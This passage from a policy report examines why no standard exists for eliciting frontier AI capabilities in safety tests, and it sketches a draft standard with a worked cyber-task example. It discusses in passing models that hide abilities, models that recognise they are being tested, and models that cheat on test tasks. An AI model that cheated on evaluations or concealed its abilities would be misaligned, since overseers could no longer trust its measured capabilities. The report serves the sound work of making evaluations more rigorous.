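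Barnett and Thiergart give the most far-reaching technical explanation. They write that there are "no principled methods" for telling whether testers have elicited a model's abilities as well as possible, and that more thorough testing can't solve this as long as testers judge a model by its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that current tests can't rule out a particular harmful capability. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI products. Many were probably variations on the same trick, and they were ways round safeguards rather than hidden abilities. Even so, the total suggests that a team would have to try a very large number of approaches before it could claim to have tried everything.

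So a standard could certify how much effort testers made, but not the limit of a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse if testers consistently did better than attackers, but they doubt that current tests meet this condition. A standard can describe the comparison between testers and attackers in terms of skill, money, time and access. The comparison is hardest for attackers backed by a government, because information about what governments can do is classified.

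Another technical explanation is that methods go out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for AI agents, points out that AI capabilities shift every few months, so best practice for evaluation has to change as well. Methods also transfer poorly between models, as AISI found. But some advice has lasted. In March 2024, METR told testers to keep their final test tasks separate and to read the transcripts of failed runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave much the same advice in July 2026, after more than two years of new models. The pace of change is a good reason not to standardise a particular prompt or scaffold, but it doesn't justify leaving these steps optional.

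The effort a test needs also depends on the attacker it represents, since a test that represents a novice with a chatbot would badly underestimate a government laboratory. A standard could therefore define several levels of attacker. This is feasible, because the EU's code already describes the attackers that companies must protect their model weights against, including their number and budget. At present, most outsiders never learn which attacker a tester had in mind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company only half marks for its elicitation because the company listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools without connecting them to what attackers might do.

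### Slow procedures and missing authority

An ISO standard usually takes about three years, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). A standard begun when METR published its guidelines would be due around March 2027, but there is little sign that anyone started one. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) deliberately leaves out specific technical requirements. The slow process would therefore explain a delay better than it explains why nobody seems to have started writing a standard.

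There are also faster routes to a standard. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* suggests that companies could reach a consensus on early signs of dangerous abilities through the Frontier Model Forum, and that formal bodies could build on it. The same approach applies to fine-tuning and elicitation. The paper's precedent is SERT, a standard for measuring the energy efficiency of servers that began in an industry consortium. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives the example of TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, which outpaced OSI, a more rigid alternative.

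TCP/IP is an imperfect precedent for an elicitation standard. If two computers use incompatible protocols, they can't connect, so everyone involved notices the fault and wants it fixed. Weak elicitation produces a low score with no visible fault, and the developer may benefit from that score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a closer precedent. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before publishing version 1. A similar group could presumably write the first version of an elicitation standard without waiting for ISO.

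The lack of a clear authority explains more. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes standards for outside assessment as "nascent" and says that evaluators usually work under custom, confidential contracts. If METR negotiates better access with one company, other evaluators may never learn the terms, let alone demand them. Kalkar and colleagues add that the institutions needed to certify evaluators and validate their methods don't exist yet. The EU's AI Office has the power to judge a developer's elicitation but has not said how much is enough. In the United States, NIST can write guidance but can't make developers follow it. Its latest draft favours custom-built evaluations over "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

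### What companies stand to lose

The cost of testing is a weak explanation for the lack of a standard among the largest developers. METR designed its protocol to cost a few million dollars at most, far less than training a frontier model costs. Cost is a better explanation for small companies that release open weights.

Delay probably matters more. McCaslin and colleagues say developers typically write their model reports on "aggressive commercial schedules" and testers often work under intense time pressure. If only one company adds a month of fine-tuning, it may lose customers to its rivals. This explains why no company wants to go first, but it also gives careful companies a reason to want a rule that binds their competitors.

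Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of a standard. McCaslin and colleagues, too, would let developers give dangerous details to a government institute instead of publishing them. Secrecy therefore limits what the public can see more than it limits what a standard can require.

Companies may also not want to find a reason to hold back a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) offers indirect and inconclusive evidence of this. It found that developers report least in areas where bad results could harm their reputation or attract regulators, with scores near zero for privacy, labour and the environment. However, interviewees also blamed a shortage of staff and of meaningful tests, and the study did not cover dangerous capabilities.

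In their lobbying, the companies seem to support shared guidance that leaves each of them free to decide. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommends separate testing guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, so the industry does not oppose all work on the subject. But the Forum asked for this guidance in an appendix, and the appendices in NIST's outline contain examples and summaries of methods rather than requirements. The Forum also offered its own reports as source material, including *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes outside assessments as something companies use "where appropriate".

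On balance, the technical problems explain why no standard can promise that a model is incapable of something, but not why there is no minimum standard. The more likely reason is that no body with authority has made one a priority, and the companies with the most expertise have little reason to press for a rule that could delay their own releases. The evidence about motives is circumstantial, though, and some developers have promised more than anyone required.

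### The case against standardising now

A fixed recipe would be easy to game. If a standard required testers to fine-tune on 200 demonstrations, a developer could comply by using 200 poor ones. Yet Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a weaker model leave much of a hidden ability unrecovered. Kalkar and colleagues worry more generally that evaluation will become a commodity, with streamlined checklists replacing scientific work.

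A standard could also keep weak testing practices in place. If one had adopted METR's 2024 view that agents make poor use of very large budgets, testers in 2026 might be stopping far below the 100 million tokens at which the models AISI tested were still improving. A developer that stopped that early could show a court or a customer that it had followed the standard.

These are good objections to requiring a list of techniques, but a standard could require outcomes and evidence instead. Under METR's protocol, for example, elicitation is adequate if another team couldn't "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance. A developer that used 200 poor demonstrations would fail, because another team could easily do better with good ones. The drawback is that somebody has to pay the other team.

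Minimum requirements are meant to keep developers from doing nothing while experts debate the best method. Developers may do no more than the minimum, so a standard should also impose a general duty to go further when better methods exist. The "state of the art" clause in the EU's code already imposes such a duty on companies that signed it, but without a minimum.

Regular revision would keep the minimum up to date, but METR warns that a developer who revises a test after a model crosses a threshold will have both the motive and the opportunity to produce the result it wants. A standard could fix its revision dates in advance and judge each model by the version in force when the testers registered their plan. It could also require testers to rerun one older model under each new version, so that readers can tell whether a score changed because of the model or the rules.

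A standard could introduce its requirements in stages. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable methods, and adding obligations as the methods improve. For elicitation, a standard could require separate test data now, but it could not yet prescribe how to fine-tune a model for open-ended research.

Waiting is also risky. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that if standards bodies are too slow, large companies' practices become the standard by default and are then hard to replace. The paper is about how AI systems connect with each other, but the same could happen with safety tests if auditors get used to checking each company against its own policies.

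### How other fields handle changing methods

Laboratories that test water, food or materials can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence in testing. A laboratory has to show that it can carry out published methods properly and validate any method it has invented or changed. Because the standard doesn't prescribe a method for every substance, a laboratory can adopt a better technique without waiting for a new edition to replace the current one, from 2017. Accreditation covers a specific list of tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead isn't automatically accredited to measure bacteria.

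Kalkar and colleagues note that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that can't support the conclusion. To check the evaluators, they recommend the kind of proficiency tests that forensic laboratories use, hidden among routine cases where possible. In AI, evaluators could be tested on models with planted abilities. But the comparison with laboratory testing fails because someone can prepare a water sample with a known lead content, while nobody knows the true maximum ability of a frontier model.

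Drug testing deals more directly with the problem of a negative result. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, calls for data showing that an analytical procedure suits its purpose. Chemists often get this data by adding a known amount of an impurity to a sample and measuring how much the procedure finds. They also work out the smallest amount the procedure can detect. If they then find nothing, they can report that any impurity is below that limit, rather than claim that there is none.

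An elicitation team could similarly report that the model scored 30 and that the same methods had recovered at least 75% of the hidden performance in ten test models. But a chemist adds the same impurity they are looking for, whereas a lock planted in a test model may differ from whatever hides an ability in a real one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which an impurity can't do.

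Elicitation most resembles penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computer systems. The company and the testers agree on the targets, the starting access and the time allowed, and the testers then use whatever works. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires such tests at least once a year and after any significant change. The method must be documented and based on accepted approaches, but testers are free to use the latest attacks. Even if they find no weaknesses, a different team or more time might reveal some.

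The comparison fails after the test because a client can usually repair a weakness that somebody finds later, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. The incentives also differ. A bank wants its testers to find security holes because it would suffer from a break-in. If testers miss a dangerous ability in an AI model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, while finding the ability could delay the developer's release. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the related point that a standard for liability insurance has to address the risks a client poses to contractors and the public.

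### An illustrative standard

The table illustrates what a first version of an elicitation standard could contain for cyber tests scored out of 100. Its requirements combine proposals from several sources with invented rules and numbers, which are marked in the last column.

| Subject | Illustrative requirement | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and budget | Before testing, state the attacker's skill, staff, money, time and access, such as five engineers with $500,000 and three months | NIST's draft AI 800-1 for describing likely attackers; nobody for these figures |
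| Model version | Test the version due for release and one that almost never refuses, and use the higher score | McCaslin and colleagues for testing both; METR for using the best version |
| Compulsory fine-tuning | Fine-tune if attackers could train the model, or if the developer treats the score as a limit on what the model itself can do | OpenAI's 2025 framework for the rule on attackers; nobody for the rest in this form, though METR wants basic fine-tuning in every test |
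| Data separation | Improve methods on one set of tasks and take the final score from another | AISI and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Minimum effort | Provide tools, 20 business days, and computation worth twice the human cost of each task; if fine-tuning is compulsory, use 200 correct demonstrations and three training runs | METR for the computation; the EU code for the days; nobody for the training figures |
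| Stopping rule | Stop when two successive doublings of the run-time budget each add less than three points, when the testers have matched the attacker's budget, or when the score crosses the threshold | Wei and colleagues for continuing until the score stops rising; nobody for the rest |
| Refusals and bugs | Fix the cause and repeat the run, and count any run left unfixed as a success | METR allows both treatments; nobody for this order |
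| Cheating | Define it before the test, repair the task and repeat the run; if that is impossible, count the run as a success | METR for repairing the task; nobody for the default |
| Safety margin | Keep the top of the 95% confidence interval at least 10 points below the threshold after fine-tuning, or 20 points below without it | METR for the interval; the EU code for having a margin; nobody for its size |
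| Report | Publish every score and the details on STREAM's elicitation list, and give dangerous details to an institute that confirms them | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Outside check | If the score supports a release, let a second team with proven skill try to beat it, and use the higher score | METR for the second team; Kalkar and colleagues for proving skill; nobody for making it compulsory |
| Retesting | Test again after six months, after a new version or a new tool, or when somebody publishes a method that beats the score | Kalkar and colleagues for new versions; *Frontier AI Auditing* for monitoring changes such as new tools; nobody for the full list |

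Testing both versions of the model is useful because training a model not to refuse can damage it, which can offset the expected gain in score from removing refusals. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

The stopping rule requires two doublings because one flat result could be due to chance. Even if testers run each of 100 tasks five times at each budget, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about three points. A real gain of five points would measure as less than three points about a quarter of the time.

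The rule on cheating is harsh. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have meant using METR's figure of over 270 hours, which probably overstates what the model can do, unless METR could repair the tasks and run them again. But developers can avoid this by building tasks that are harder to cheat on. The Network's suggestions include cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it and using a language model to scan transcripts for cheating.

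Under STREAM, a report must at least list the prompts, tools, scaffolds and any fine-tuning for each test. For full credit, it must also describe the training data and give limits such as the maximum number of tokens. McCaslin and colleagues want this detail because readers learn very little from a phrase such as "custom fine-tuning".

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives a good reason for tying new tests to changes in the product. A company can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter. It may also run specialised versions that an audit of the main product would miss. The draft standard would therefore need to cover each version that could plausibly cause severe harm, including those only staff use.

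### Applying it to the 100 cyber tasks

In the invented example, the model solved 20 of 100 tasks with a careful prompt, 38 with tools and 56 after fine-tuning. The developer's threshold for extra safeguards was 50. Except where the table shows otherwise, the developer keeps the weights private and does not sell fine-tuning. Attackers can build their own tools.

| Test report | Does it conform? | What follows |
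|---|---|---|
| 20, with a prompt only | No, because the testers provided no tools | It can't support a release |
| 38 with tools, as an estimate of what outsiders could do | Yes, if the testers met the other requirements | Extra safeguards, because the top of the interval is about 47.5 and the limit is 30 |
| 38 with tools, as a limit on what the model itself can do | No, because this claim requires fine-tuning | The developer has to fine-tune or drop the claim |
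| 38 with tools, for a model with public weights | No, because attackers could train it | The developer has to fine-tune before release |
| 38, after the testers fine-tuned the model and left out the 56 | No, because a report must include every score | The developer has to publish the 56 |
| 56 after fine-tuning, with the lower scores included | Yes, if the testers met the other requirements | Extra safeguards |

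A safety margin can't replace a minimum level of effort, as the weakest test shows. Its score of 20 has a confidence interval that reaches about 28, below the limit of 30 for a test without fine-tuning. If the standard required only a margin, the developer could release the model without extra safeguards because its testers had made little effort.

Both of the conforming reports lead to extra safeguards, so the draft would settle this case even though the two scores fall on opposite sides of 50. The developer couldn't turn the 38 into a pass by fine-tuning the model to qualify for the smaller margin, because the highest score counts and a fine-tuned model can solve at most 30 of the 100 tasks and still pass.

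A critic could reasonably call that too strict, because a model whose true maximum was 38% would get safeguards that the developer's own threshold doesn't require. The developer could reduce the problem by writing more tasks. With 400 tasks, the confidence interval would be about half as wide, and the pass mark after fine-tuning would rise from 30% to 35%. Most of the remaining strictness comes from the 10-point margin, which a later version of the standard could shrink if outside teams rarely beat developers' scores by that much. A developer could also skip the tests by treating the model as above the threshold and applying the safeguards.

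The draft works less well for abilities that nobody can demonstrate. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of finding kinds of security flaw that no human has discovered. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. Under this draft, the developer could then report the score but couldn't use it as an upper limit on the model's own ability.

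Applying all of this to every test would be expensive. METR's protocol allows a few million dollars and about a month for one evaluation, and a second team that worked as hard could roughly double both. According to AISI, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises testers with limited resources to first work out which results would affect a decision. On that principle, the full requirements could apply only where a developer relies on a low score to release a model or to leave out a safeguard.
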